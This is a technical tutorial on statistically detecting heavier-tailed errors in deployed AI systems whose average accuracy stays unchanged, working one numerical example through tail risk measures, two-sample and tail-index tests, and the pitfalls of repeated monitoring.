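# Detecting Heavier-Tailed Errors in Deployed AI Systems When Average Performance Is Unchanged

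## What it means for a tail to get heavier while the average stays the same

A deployed AI system is one that people already rely on, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a program that estimates which hospital patients will deteriorate. Operators usually track the quality of such a system with an average, such as the share of its answers that are correct. That average can hold steady while the worst outputs become more frequent or more severe. Statisticians call this a heavier tail, where the tail is the worst small fraction of outputs. Much of the vocabulary comes from finance and insurance, where a few large losses can outweigh thousands of small ones. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, call a model unsafe for uses such as medical decision support if its mean error is low but its losses have a heavy upper tail.

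To identify the worst outputs, a judge, either a person or another model, gives each output a severity score, where 0 means harmless and higher scores mean worse. The operator can then track two averages, accuracy (here, the share of outputs that score 0) and mean severity. To look for a change, the operator compares a baseline window of earlier outputs with a current window of later ones.

### A running example

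Suppose the judge uses only four scores: 0 for a harmless output, 1 for a slip, 10 for a serious error and 100 for a disaster. Each window holds 10,000 outputs.

| Severity | Baseline window | Current window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| 1 | 900 (9%) | 940 (9.4%) |
| 10 | 99 (0.99%) | 55 (0.55%) |
| 100 | 1 (0.01%) | 5 (0.05%) |

Accuracy is 90% in both windows. Mean severity is 0.090 + 0.099 + 0.010 = 0.199 in the baseline window and 0.094 + 0.055 + 0.050 = 0.199 in the current one. An operator's charts of both measures would be flat, even though disasters have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The averages stayed the same because serious errors became less frequent and slips became more frequent.

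Whether the means are equal depends on the numbers assigned to the severity grades. With the same error counts, if a disaster scored 200 instead of 100, mean severity would rise from 0.209 to 0.249 rather than stay the same. If it scored 50, the mean would fall from 0.194 to 0.174. Anyone who reports an unchanged average should therefore also report the number assigned to each grade.

### Exceedance rate, quantile and expected shortfall

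The simplest way to describe a tail is by its exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose severity is at or above a fixed threshold. In the example, this rate rises fivefold at a threshold of 100, stays at 10% at a threshold of 1, and falls from 1.00% to 0.60% at a threshold of 10. An operator who counts "serious errors or worse", which uses the threshold of 10, would therefore report an improvement.

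A quantile is the smallest severity that at least a chosen share of outputs, say 99%, do not exceed. In finance, a high quantile of losses is called the value at risk. Exactly 99% of outputs score 1 or less in the baseline window and 99.4% do in the current window, so the 99% quantile is 1 in both. The 99.9% quantile is also the same in both windows, at 10, but the 99.99% quantile rises from 10 to 100.

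The words "at least" make this a lower quantile. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, distinguish it from an upper quantile, which requires that *more than* the stated share lie at or below the value. The two usually agree for smooth distributions but can differ greatly for scores with only a few levels. In the example, the upper 99% quantile falls from 10 before the change to 1 after it, an apparent tenfold improvement that comes from the convention alone. All quantiles below are lower quantiles.

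A deeper fault of value at risk, as Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall*, is that it gives the smallest loss among the worst cases and so ignores how much worse the others are. They proposed using the average loss among the worst cases instead, which is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is calculated by sorting the outputs from worst to mildest, keeping a stated fraction from the worst end, and taking the mean of their losses.

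In the example, expected shortfall at 1% is the mean over the worst 100 outputs. In the baseline window, these are one disaster and 99 serious errors, which total 1,090. In the current window, they are five disasters, 55 serious errors and 40 slips, which also total 1,090, so expected shortfall at 1% is 10.9 in both windows. For the worst 0.1%, or ten outputs, the total rises from 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 to 5 × 100 + 5 × 10 = 550, so expected shortfall rises from 19 to 55.

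| Measure | Baseline | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance rate at 10 | 1.00% | 0.60% |
| Exceedance rate at 100 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% quantile | 10 | 10 |
| 99.99% quantile | 10 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 19 | 55 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.01% | 100 | 100 |

The last row shows that a narrower tail is not always a better place to look. The single worst output in 10,000 is a disaster in both windows, and nothing on the scale is worse. Expected shortfall registers this change only for fractions strictly between 0.01% and 1%, and most strongly at 0.05%, where it goes from 28 to 100. An operator who settled on the worst 1%, a perfectly ordinary choice, would have missed it with unlimited data. (With limited data a narrow tail has its own price, since so few outputs fall in it.)

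Published formulas for CVaR do not all compute the same thing. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms in language models, defines it as the mean of all values at or above the value at risk, and so does Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, an essay on monitoring clinical AI. For continuous losses that is the same as expected shortfall. With ties it is not, because the outputs that share the threshold value can make up far more than the intended fraction. The 99% quantile in the example is 1, and a tenth of all outputs score 1 or more, so the formula yields 1.99 in both windows where the worst 1% really average 10.9. At the 99.9% level it yields 10.9 and then 17.5, against true values of 19 and 55. The remedy of Acerbi and Tasche is to count only as many of the tied outputs as the fraction has room for. Written for severities, with L for the score, τ for the fraction and q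 for the quantile at 1 − τ:

ES(τ) = (1/τ) × ( E[L × 1{L > q}] + q × (τ − P(L > q)) )

The first term sums all scores strictly worse than q, and the second fills the rest of the tail with outputs that score exactly q. Severity rubrics with few levels often produce ties, so the second term matters more for AI outputs than for most portfolios.

### The mean-preserving spread

So far, "heavier" has meant that a chosen number went up. Economists have a stricter definition that does not depend on choosing a level. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) examines when one random quantity is more variable than another with the same mean. It builds its answer from one operation, the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards on both sides without changing the mean.

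Their version takes probability from two middle points and gives it to two outer ones. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, showed that one middle point is enough, and the running example is exactly one of their three-point moves. Of every 10,000 outputs, 44 leave severity 10. Forty of them land on 1 and improve by 9 points each, 360 in all; four land on 100 and worsen by 90 points each, again 360. (The 1970 proof contained a slip, a strict inequality where a weak one belonged, that would have ruled out just this three-point case. Rasmusen and Petrakis repaired it.)

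Let F(x) be the share of baseline outputs with severity at most x, and G(x) the same share in the current window. The current distribution is a spread of the baseline exactly when the running total of G − F, accumulated from the bottom of the scale upwards, never falls below zero and returns to zero at the top. In the example, the difference is zero between 0 and 1. It is 0.004 between 1 and 10, which brings the total to 0.036, and −0.0004 between 10 and 100, which brings the total back to zero. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this condition is equivalent to two others. One is that the new distribution equals the old one plus noise whose mean is zero at every starting value. The other is that every risk-averse person, offered the two as gambles, would prefer the old one or be indifferent. They proved this for quantities within a bounded range, which suits a severity rubric with a top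 score.

The notion has a useful consequence for monitoring. Expected shortfall can also be written as a minimum, a form that Löhr and colleagues use:

ES(τ) = min over v of { v + (1/τ) × E[max(L − v, 0)] }

For any fixed v, max(L − v, 0) is a convex function of severity, which means its graph never bends downwards. A mean-preserving spread can only raise the expectation of a convex function or leave it unchanged, so the whole bracket cannot fall for any v, and neither can its minimum. Expected shortfall therefore cannot fall at any level under a pure spread, though it may stay the same at a badly chosen level, as it did at 1%. Exceedance rates can fall under such a spread, as the rate at severity 10 did.

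Variance is a poor test for a spread. A spread always raises the variance (in the example from about 2.0 to 5.6), but a higher variance at the same mean does not imply a spread. Suppose the current window had instead held 8,910 harmless outputs, 1,020 slips, 67 serious errors and 3 disasters. Mean severity is still 0.199, and the variance rises to about 3.7. Expected shortfall of the worst 0.1% rises from 19 to 37, but that of the worst 10% falls from 1.99 to 1.90, so neither distribution is a spread of the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz state that their ordering is only partial, and that for such a pair some risk-averse people will prefer one distribution and some the other. In such cases, whether the tail got heavier depends on which part of the tail one cares about.

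In practice, one can use the strict definition, a mean-preserving spread, or a looser one, in which expected shortfall at a level chosen in advance rises while mean severity does not. The looser definition is easier to test, but it requires choosing the level, which means deciding which harms count.

### Tail index, tail mass and tail shape

The measures above describe a tail at chosen points. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record losses, tries to describe how it continues. It rests on a limit theorem. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, restate it: for most common continuous distributions, once the threshold u is high enough, the excess over u approximately follows one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution,

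P(L − u > x, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ (xi), the shape parameter, serves here as the tail index. *Gradient boosting with extreme-value theory for wildfire prediction* (2021) sets out the three cases. If ξ is positive, the tail decays as a power law: far enough out, doubling the excess multiplies its probability by a constant, which is a quarter for ξ = 0.5 and a half for ξ = 1. If ξ is zero the decay is exponential, and if ξ is negative there is a largest possible value. Larger ξ means a heavier tail. Many authors use α = 1/ξ for positive ξ and call *that* the tail index, as *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) does, and then the larger number belongs to the lighter tail.

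The tail index ξ can rise while the average stays the same. Under the formula, the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is between 0 and 1, so it is 10 both for σ = 8 with ξ = 0.2 and for σ = 5 with ξ = 0.5. The chance of an excess above 100 is about 1 in 525 in the first setting and 1 in 121 in the second. The share of excesses above 10 falls from 33% to 25%, much as serious errors became rarer in the running example.

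This kind of change affects the tail's shape, which is how severity is spread among the outputs in the tail, rather than its mass, which is how many outputs are in the tail. Bladt and Henningsen (2026), in *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes*, study insurance claims under a model in which the mass varies over time but the tail index does not. Extreme claims may be twice as common in one year as in another, but an extreme claim is no more likely to be enormous. A monitor that estimates only ξ would miss this change in frequency.

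Mass and shape can also move in opposite directions. If the tail in the running example starts at severity 10, its mass drops from 1.00% to 0.60% of outputs, while the share of disasters within it climbs from 1% to about 8%. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) found a weak relation between mass and shape in real data from 21 language models. It measured shape with a slope borrowed from earthquake statistics, where a smaller slope means a heavier tail. Across the models, this slope had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with upper-tail mass.

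### Scores with a ceiling

A power law gives some probability to every severity, however large, so a bounded score, such as one that stops at 100, cannot have a power-law tail. A positive ξ fitted to a bounded score describes the middle of the scale at best.

Coarse grading is a further problem. Hitz and colleagues note that the generalized Pareto curve is continuous and allows no ties, and that several common count distributions do not meet the conditions of the theorem behind it. They offer two discrete alternatives, but only for quantities with no upper limit, and rubric scores usually have one. Wang's severity scale, for example, runs from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, with 0 for a correct answer and the top scores for confident fabrication. He concedes that he cannot make claims about asymptotic heavy tails on such a scale, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean only that the frequency of errors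 falls more slowly than an exponential curve as severity rises across the eight positive levels.

For a bounded score, a heavier tail means more outputs at or near the worst value. The exceedance rate at the top grades or expected shortfall at a suitable level will measure this. But because the judge's score is capped at 100, disasters could become ten times as harmful without changing any measure in the tables above. Money lost and hours of outage have no fixed maximum, so estimating ξ is at least meaningful for them.

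### Severity, failure probability and prediction error

"The tail of an AI system" may refer to the tail of any of three distributions. The running example and Wang's benchmark both concern the distribution of severity across outputs, with one score per output.

The probability that a system fails on a given prompt, the text a user sends, has its own distribution across prompts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer a thousand times may get a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this probability for individual prompts, down to about 1 in 10,000, and criticize safety evaluations for looking for inputs that cause harm while neglecting the randomness in outputs. One system might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster on every prompt,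 while another produces a disaster every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Their severity distributions across outputs can be identical, but failure probability across prompts has no tail in the first system and an extreme one in the second, and the two would need very different repairs. *SHARP* also works across prompts, computing one cumulative risk value for each, so its worst 5% are prompts rather than outputs.

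Systems that predict numbers have a tail of prediction error, the gap between forecast and outcome. Chakraborty simulates a clinical risk model over twelve months in which the AUC stays near 0.83 while CVaR at the 95% level climbs from 0.08 to 0.28. The AUC depends only on ranking, as it is the chance that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Chakraborty acknowledges that this is a toy example, and it is not quite a case of an unchanged average. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk, rose from 0.02 to 0.12, so a monitor of the average error could have picked up the change.

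### What can change a tail

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a behavioural tail jointly by the model, the performance metric and the distribution of inputs, so a heavier tail need not mean a worse model. New weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may fix a common, moderate error but introduce a rare, serious one. A fault in the hardware or software that runs the model may garble a small share of answers even though the weights are the same. A new system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, may be harmless on ordinary requests but cause errors on unusual ones. The tail can also get heavier with no change to the system, if users start asking the questions it has always handled worst.

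## Statistical theory: comparing two batches of outputs

Any two windows of outputs will differ a little, even if neither the system nor its users have changed. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which states exactly what "no change" means, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. That probability is the p-value, and most analysts treat a value below 5% as evidence of a change. Tests for tails differ mainly in their null hypotheses. If a change leaves a test's null hypothesis true, collecting more data will not help the test detect it. The tests are also designed to be run once, after all the data have been collected, so an operator who repeats one every morning will get too many false alarms.

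### Exceedance counts

The simplest null hypothesis is that the exceedance rate at a fixed threshold is the same in both windows. Suppose the windows are equally large and contain K exceedances in total. If the rate has not changed, each exceedance was equally likely to fall in either window, so the number in the current window follows a Binomial(K, 1/2) distribution. If the windows differ in size, the probability changes from 1/2 to the current window's share of all outputs in the two windows.

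If the baseline window has 2 events and the current one has 11, the p-value is the chance of getting 11 or more heads in 13 fair coin tosses, which is (78 + 13 + 1)/8,192, or about 0.011. This p-value is one-sided because it includes only results that look like a worsening.

In the running example, disasters rise from 1 to 5. The chance of 5 or more heads in 6 tosses is 7/64, about 0.11, so this fivefold increase is not statistically significant. At a threshold of 10, where the count falls from 100 to 60, the p-value for an improvement is about 0.001.

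The test assumes nothing about the shape of the severity distribution, so it works for both coarse rubrics and losses with no upper limit. It requires independent events. If one user retries the same prompt eleven times and gets the same harmful answer, those events are closer to one event than to eleven, and it would be safer to count affected users. The operator must also fix the threshold before seeing the data. Anyone who tries several thresholds can divide the 5% significance level among them. The result of 2 against 11 then remains significant with three thresholds (a limit of 0.017 each) but not with five (0.010).

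This test does not measure how far above the threshold an output lies. If ten errors already above a threshold of 10 became far more severe, the count would stay the same.

### Differences in quantiles and expected shortfall

The operator can instead compare a quantile, or expected shortfall, between the windows. The null hypothesis is that the chosen measure is equal in both. The test statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. In large samples it roughly follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

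Fan, Glynn and Pelger (2018), in *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series*, derived standard errors for both measures in data that may be correlated over time. For n independent outputs, with τ for the tail fraction and q for the quantile at 1 − τ, their formulas reduce to:

SE(quantile) = √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

SE(expected shortfall) = √(Var[max(L − q, 0)]/n) / τ

The density f(q) measures how concentrated outputs are around severity q. In a sparse tail, the density is low, so the quantile estimate is uncertain. The second formula holds because expected shortfall is roughly q plus 1/τ times the mean excess over q. The factor 1/τ also multiplies any noise in that mean, and it equals 1,000 for the worst 0.1% of outputs.

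Fan and colleagues assume a positive, continuous density near the quantile and few ties. For expected shortfall, they also require slightly more than a finite variance. Severity rubrics violate the first two conditions. In the running example, exactly 1% of baseline outputs score 10 or more, so in new windows from the same system the 99% quantile would be 1 about half the time and 10 otherwise. Fan and colleagues estimate expected shortfall by summing every score at or above the quantile and dividing by τn. For the worst 0.1% of the baseline window, this would give 109, although the maximum score is 100. Acerbi and Tasche's correction for ties reduces the estimate to 19.

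With that correction, expected shortfall at 0.1% is 10 plus 9 times the number of disasters, provided there are no more than ten. It rises from 19 to 55 as the number of disasters rises from 1 to 5. The standard errors are 9.0 and 20.1, which combine to 22.0, so the difference of 36 is 1.63 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.05. The exceedance test gave 0.11 for the same six disasters. The normal approximation makes the p-value too small when the counts are this low.

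A permutation test avoids the approximation. The analyst pools the outputs, splits them at random into two new windows, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often a gap of 36 or more arises by chance. In the example, the p-value is again 0.11. However, the test uses a stricter null hypothesis, that the two windows have the same distribution throughout.

Correlated outputs need a different method, because their full standard errors include the correlation between outputs at every time lag. Sectioning, one of the methods Fan and colleagues use, avoids estimating those correlations. It splits a window into equal consecutive stretches, estimates expected shortfall in each, and uses the spread of those estimates to measure the uncertainty. Each stretch must be long enough to contain enough tail outputs for the estimate. Fan and colleagues also offer a test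 for a change in expected shortfall at an unknown date. The test divides its statistic by a quantity computed from the same data, so that the unknown standard error cancels.

A quantile test misses any change beyond the quantile, and an expected-shortfall test misses changes that do not change the mean of the chosen fraction, as at 1% in the running example.

### Why the bootstrap can fail

Many analysts use the bootstrap instead of the formulas. They draw n outputs from the window with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat. They use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

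The bootstrap does not work for the mean of data with infinite variance, which includes power-law tails with ξ above 1/2. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) recounts the proof that Athreya published in 1987. When the variance is infinite, the distribution of bootstrap means stays random as the sample grows, instead of settling into a fixed shape as it does when the variance is finite. Two operators with enormous samples from the same system would therefore still get different error bars.

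The limit formula in *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) shows why this happens. A few very large observations dominate the sum, and the number of times each appears in a resample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The largest loss is therefore absent from about 37% of resamples, present once in another 37%, and present twice in 18%. The bootstrap results mostly reflect how often that one loss was drawn. Expected shortfall is a mean over the tail, so it has the same problem.

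Drawing fewer than n outputs repairs the bootstrap for the mean, provided the number drawn shrinks towards zero as a share of n as n grows. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) proposes drawing from a partly parametric model instead of from the raw sample. Smaller resamples do not always work, though. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) constructs a tail in which the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/(2 log x), and proves that the bootstrap variance of even the median then grows without limit. Tails in practice are likely to be far lighter than this.

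A capped severity score always has finite variance, so Athreya's result does not apply to it, but the bootstrap still fails in the same way when a window contains very few disasters. In resamples of the baseline window, expected shortfall at 0.1% is 10, 19 or 28, with the same probabilities of 37%, 37% and 18%. If a system averages one disaster per 10,000 outputs, 37% of windows of that size will contain none. Every resample of such a window gives an expected shortfall of exactly 10, so the bootstrap standard error is zero.

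### Whole-distribution tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the broadest null hypothesis, that both windows come from the same distribution. At each severity, it compares the two windows' shares of outputs at or below that severity. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between those shares. In the running example, D is 0.004, the gap at severity 1, while the gap at severity 10 is 0.0004. D therefore comes from the middle of the scale and reflects an improvement, the fall in serious errors.

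Meissner (2012), in *A Tail Sensitive Test for Cumulative Distribution Functions*, gives the scaling needed to judge this number: D divided by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the window sizes. The 5% critical value, the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, is about 1.36. With 10,000 outputs per window the scaled distance is 0.28. A gap of 0.004 reaches 1.36 only at about 230,000 outputs per window, and the gap due to disasters alone would need about 23 million. (The usual critical value assumes no ties and is too strict for four grades. A permutation version would bring the first figure down to roughly 43,000.)

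However, both curves must reach 1 at the top of the scale, so the gap between them must be small there, as *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (Sadhanala, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains. Chance gaps are also small there, but the test applies the same critical value everywhere. That value is 2.7 standard deviations of chance variation at the median, nearly 14 at the 99% point and 136 at the 99.99% point. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an example for the version that compares one sample with a fixed distribution. The test can fail to reject at the 10% level even when the largest five of 20 observations lie at or beyond the highest value that the null hypothesis allows.

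#### Anderson–Darling and its relatives

The Anderson–Darling test has the same null hypothesis but divides each squared gap by H(1 − H), where H is the share of outputs from both windows combined that are at or below that severity. This denominator is small at both ends of the scale, so gaps there count for more. In the running example, the squared gap at severity 1 is 100 times the one at severity 10 before the division and less than 4 times after it.

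The common form of the test then averages these weighted gaps over all outputs, which undoes much of the benefit. Slips far outnumber serious errors, so they bring the ratio back to about 45. Taking the largest standardized gap avoids this. If the operator looks only for worsening, the largest gap in the example is at a threshold of 100 and is again 1.63 standard errors, because it too compares one disaster with five. However, *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* warns that extending heavy weighting all the way into the tails makes a test overly sensitive there.

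The ordinary test compares the shares of outputs above each threshold t. The first-order version from Sadhanala and colleagues instead compares the mean of max(L − t, 0), the average excess over t, and takes the largest difference across all t. When the batches have equal average severity and scores start at 0, the difference at t is the running total that defines a mean-preserving spread, so the statistic is the peak of that total. In the example, the peak is 0.036, at t = 10, and comes entirely from disasters. Higher orders use powers of the excess, which puts more weight on the largest scores but makes the statistic noisier. When Sadhanala and colleagues simulated two normal distributions that differed only in variance, orders above two brought no further gain.

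#### Higher criticism

Higher criticism, a statistic for finding a few unusual cases among many ordinary ones, goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at 5%. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended Tukey's comparison from the 5% level to all levels. Applied to AI outputs, let S(α) be the share of current outputs that fall in the range of the baseline's worst fraction α. Then

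HC = max over α of √n × (S(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The formula measures how far the observed count exceeds the expected count at every depth of the tail, in standard deviations, and takes the largest excess. The operator therefore does not need to know in advance where the extra bad outputs will appear.

Donoho and Jin studied n normally distributed observations in which a small fraction, n^(−β), has shifted upwards by √(2r log n) standard deviations. With β above 1/2, the shifted cases are too few to move the average noticeably, so this is close to the problem of a tail that changes under a steady mean. Detection is possible in very large samples only if r exceeds a boundary:

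- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

They proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary, as does the best possible test, which needs the fraction and the shift as inputs. A test that uses only the worst observation matches higher criticism only when β is at least 3/4, which for a million outputs means about 32 bad ones or fewer.

Donoho and Jin also show where in the tail the evidence is strongest. One of their simulations shifts 1,000 of a million observations by 2.04 standard deviations. About 20,900 observations would exceed 2.04 standard deviations without the shift, and the shift adds 479, which is 3.35 times the chance variation. At twice that threshold, the expected count rises from 23 to about 44, an excess of 4.3 times the chance variation. Fewer shifted observations lie that far out, but the number of ordinary ones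 falls much faster. The best place to look moves outwards as the sample grows, so Donoho and Jin call weighted tests of the Anderson–Darling kind "dramatically inefficient" for this problem if they cover only the range between two fixed points.

These guarantees apply in the limit of very large samples, and even a huge sample can be far from that limit. For β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, a combination above the boundary, the expected signal at ten billion observations is 2.29, still below the approximate critical value of 2.50.

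The theory also treats the baseline distribution as known. In the running example, the statistic would be 4.0 if the operator knew that the baseline disaster rate was exactly 1 in 10,000, but it is only 1.63 when the rate is estimated from one disaster. *Thresholding the higher criticism test statistics for optimality in a heterogeneous setting* (2023) cites a version for two frequency tables, which is closer to what an operator needs.

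Another weakness of higher criticism is its heavy tail under the null hypothesis. A single extreme observation can make the statistic huge, and the probability that the statistic exceeds t falls only as 1/t². Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring observations whose individual p-value is 1/n or less. In the running example, a disaster has a p-value of exactly 1/10,000, so this rule would exclude all five disasters.

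### Tail-index tests

When severity has no upper limit, the operator can test whether the tail index ξ has changed. Such tests assume that the tail follows a power law, at least at sufficiently high severities.

In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high threshold and fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses above it, finding the scale σ and index ξ that make those excesses most probable. Leimenstoll and Schienle (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions*, point out that the choice of threshold matters. With k excesses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, and the two-window statistic is the difference between the fitted values of ξ divided by the combined standard error. Suppose ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the mean excess stays the same. With 100 excesses in each window, the difference is 1.56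 standard errors, just short of significance.

#### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator is simpler. Sort the severities so that L(1) is the largest, and choose how many of them, k, to use:

ξ̂ = (1/k) × [log(L(1)/L(k+1)) + … + log(L(k)/L(k+1))]

*Change-point tests for the tail parameter of Long Memory Stochastic Volatility* (Betken, Giraudo and Kulik, 2020) explains that for a power-law tail, the average of log(L/u) among outputs whose loss L exceeds a high threshold u approaches ξ. Suppose the five largest losses in a window are $40, $20, $15, $12 and $10. Using $10 as the threshold and averaging over the k = 4 larger losses gives an estimate for ξ of 0.67. If the largest loss had been $400, the estimate would be 1.24.

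The test statistic in *High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) uses the fact that the relative error of the Hill estimator is about 1/√k. To compare two windows, the analyst can divide log(ξ̂₂/ξ̂₁) by √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂). With k = 100 in each window, the current estimate must exceed the baseline by about 26% for the increase to be significant. This comparison is more precise than one using the generalized Pareto fit because the Hill estimator makes the stronger assumption that the severity itself, and not only its excess over a threshold, follows a power law. Adding a constant to every score would change the Hill estimate but not the generalized Pareto fit.

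A small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k biases it by including ordinary outputs that do not follow the power law. A common remedy, which *Extremal dependence analysis of network sessions* (2009) uses, is to plot the estimate against k and take the value where the curve is flat. This still requires a lot of judgement, and Fan and colleagues report that recommendations for change tests range from the top 5% of observations to the top 20%.

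On a graded rubric the choice of k can decide the direction of the answer. In the running example, k = 50 yields 0.05 for the baseline window and 0.23 for the current one, so the tail appears to have got heavier. With k = 100 the estimates are 2.33 and 1.50, so it appears to have got lighter. (A value above 1 would also imply an infinite mean, for scores that cannot exceed 100.)

Even with suitable data, comparing Hill estimates does not detect a change in tail mass alone or a doubling of every loss, because neither changes ξ.

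#### Kim and Lee's test for an unknown date

An operator usually knows when a new model went live, but not when users began to ask different questions. *Test for tail index change in stationary time series* (Kim and Lee, 2009) presents a test for a change in the tail index at an unknown date in one continuous record. The null hypothesis is that the record is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour, including its tail index, does not change over time.

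A cumulative sum can test whether the rate of severe errors changed at an unknown date. The analyst sets a threshold near the k-th largest severity in the whole record, then keeps a running count of exceedances through the n outputs in time order. If nothing has changed, about l/n of the exceedances should have occurred by output l. The statistic is the largest gap between the actual and expected counts, divided by √k, and a value above 1.35 is significant at 5%. Suppose a record has 100 exceedances, of which only 35 fall in the first half. The gap at the midpoint is 15, so the statistic is at least 1.5 and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change. The point where the gap is largest estimates the date of the change.

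A second version sums log excesses instead of counts and scales the result by the Hill estimate. In Kim and Lee's simulations, the counting version was more stable because it depends only on the order of the severities, not their size. Kim and Lee could not find a rule for the best k, but they suggest 50 to 100 for 1,000 observations and 100 to 200 for 3,000. For correlated data, they divide the statistic by a further factor that grows as exceedances cluster.

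Despite its name, the test responds to changes in scale as well as in the tail index. Kim and Lee prove that the counting version will eventually detect any change that raises the extreme quantiles by more than some fixed factor above 1. Doubling every loss does this and leaves ξ unchanged. Fan and colleagues write that tests based on the tail index cannot detect changes of location or scale. That holds for a comparison of two Hill estimates, each with its own threshold, but not for this test, which uses one threshold for both parts of the record. The added sensitivity is mostly useful to an operator, but an alarm does not show whether the tail changed in mass or in shape.

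An alarm also does not mean that performance got worse, because the statistic does not depend on the sign of the gap. If the two windows of the running example are laid end to end and every score of 10 or more counts as an exceedance, the first half contains 100 of the 160 exceedances, against an expected 80. The statistic is about 1.58, and the test rejects because serious errors became rarer.

### Variance and kurtosis

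The variance rises from 2.0 to 5.6 in the running example, but it also fluctuates widely between windows when the system has not changed. A single disaster supplies nearly half of the baseline's mean squared severity, so a new window from the unchanged system would have a variance near 1 if it contained no disaster and near 3 if it contained two, and both cases are common. A standard error for the variance requires a finite fourth moment (the mean of the fourth power), which a power-law tail has only if ξ is below 1/4. If ξ exceeds 1/2, the true variance is infinite, and the sample variance tends to grow as the window gets longer.

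Kurtosis can fall when disasters become more common, despite its reputation as a measure of heavy tails. It is the mean fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. In the running example, disasters become five times as common, which raises the numerator about fivefold but the denominator more than sevenfold, so kurtosis falls from about 2,400 to about 1,580. Sample kurtosis also depends on n, the number of outputs in the window. If one output is vastly worse than all the others, sample kurtosis is close to n, whether that output is a thousand or a million times worse. The standard error of sample kurtosis requires a finite eighth moment, and so ξ below 1/8.

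### Matching tests to changes

No test is best against every kind of change. Sadhanala and colleagues cite Janssen's result that any test that doesn't assume a fixed model of the data has substantial power against only a limited set of changes, so the operator has to decide which change to look for.

| Test | Change it detects | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance count | More outputs at or above a fixed threshold | How far above the threshold they lie |
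| Quantile difference | Higher severity at one chosen level | Anything beyond that level |
| Expected-shortfall difference | Higher mean severity in the worst stated fraction | Changes that leave the mean of that fraction the same |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Broad shifts, mainly in the middle of the scale | Rare outputs, unless the windows are enormous |
| Anderson–Darling | Broad shifts, with more weight at both ends | Changes confined to a handful of outputs |
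| First-order Kolmogorov–Smirnov | More total excess above some threshold, not chosen in advance | Changes smaller than the noise from the largest scores |
| Higher criticism | A small surplus of bad outputs at an unknown depth of the tail | How severe outputs are once they pass the baseline's worst |
| Generalized Pareto fit | A different spread of severity above a threshold (σ or ξ) | The number of outputs above the threshold |
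| Hill estimates in two windows | Extremes that thin out more slowly (larger ξ) | More frequent extremes, or all losses scaled up alike |
| Kim and Lee, counting version | A change in how often extremes occur, at an unknown date | Higher severity among outputs already above the threshold |

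## Statistical theory: watching a continuous stream of outputs

Because outputs keep arriving, an operator who wants to catch a change early will test every day rather than compare two windows once. If each day's outputs get their own test at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% within 14 days (1 − 0.95^14) and 79% within 30 days.

Testing all the outputs collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows this growth but does not stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a 10% error rate on coin flips whose bias never changed. A single check kept to the 10% rate, but when the test was repeated as the flips accumulated, up to 1,000 flips, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential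 estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, state that error bars for a quantile can stay valid indefinitely only if they shrink no faster than about √(log log t / t), where t is the number of outputs so far. Standard error bars shrink like 1/√t, which is slightly faster, so an operator who checks for long enough is certain to get a false alarm.

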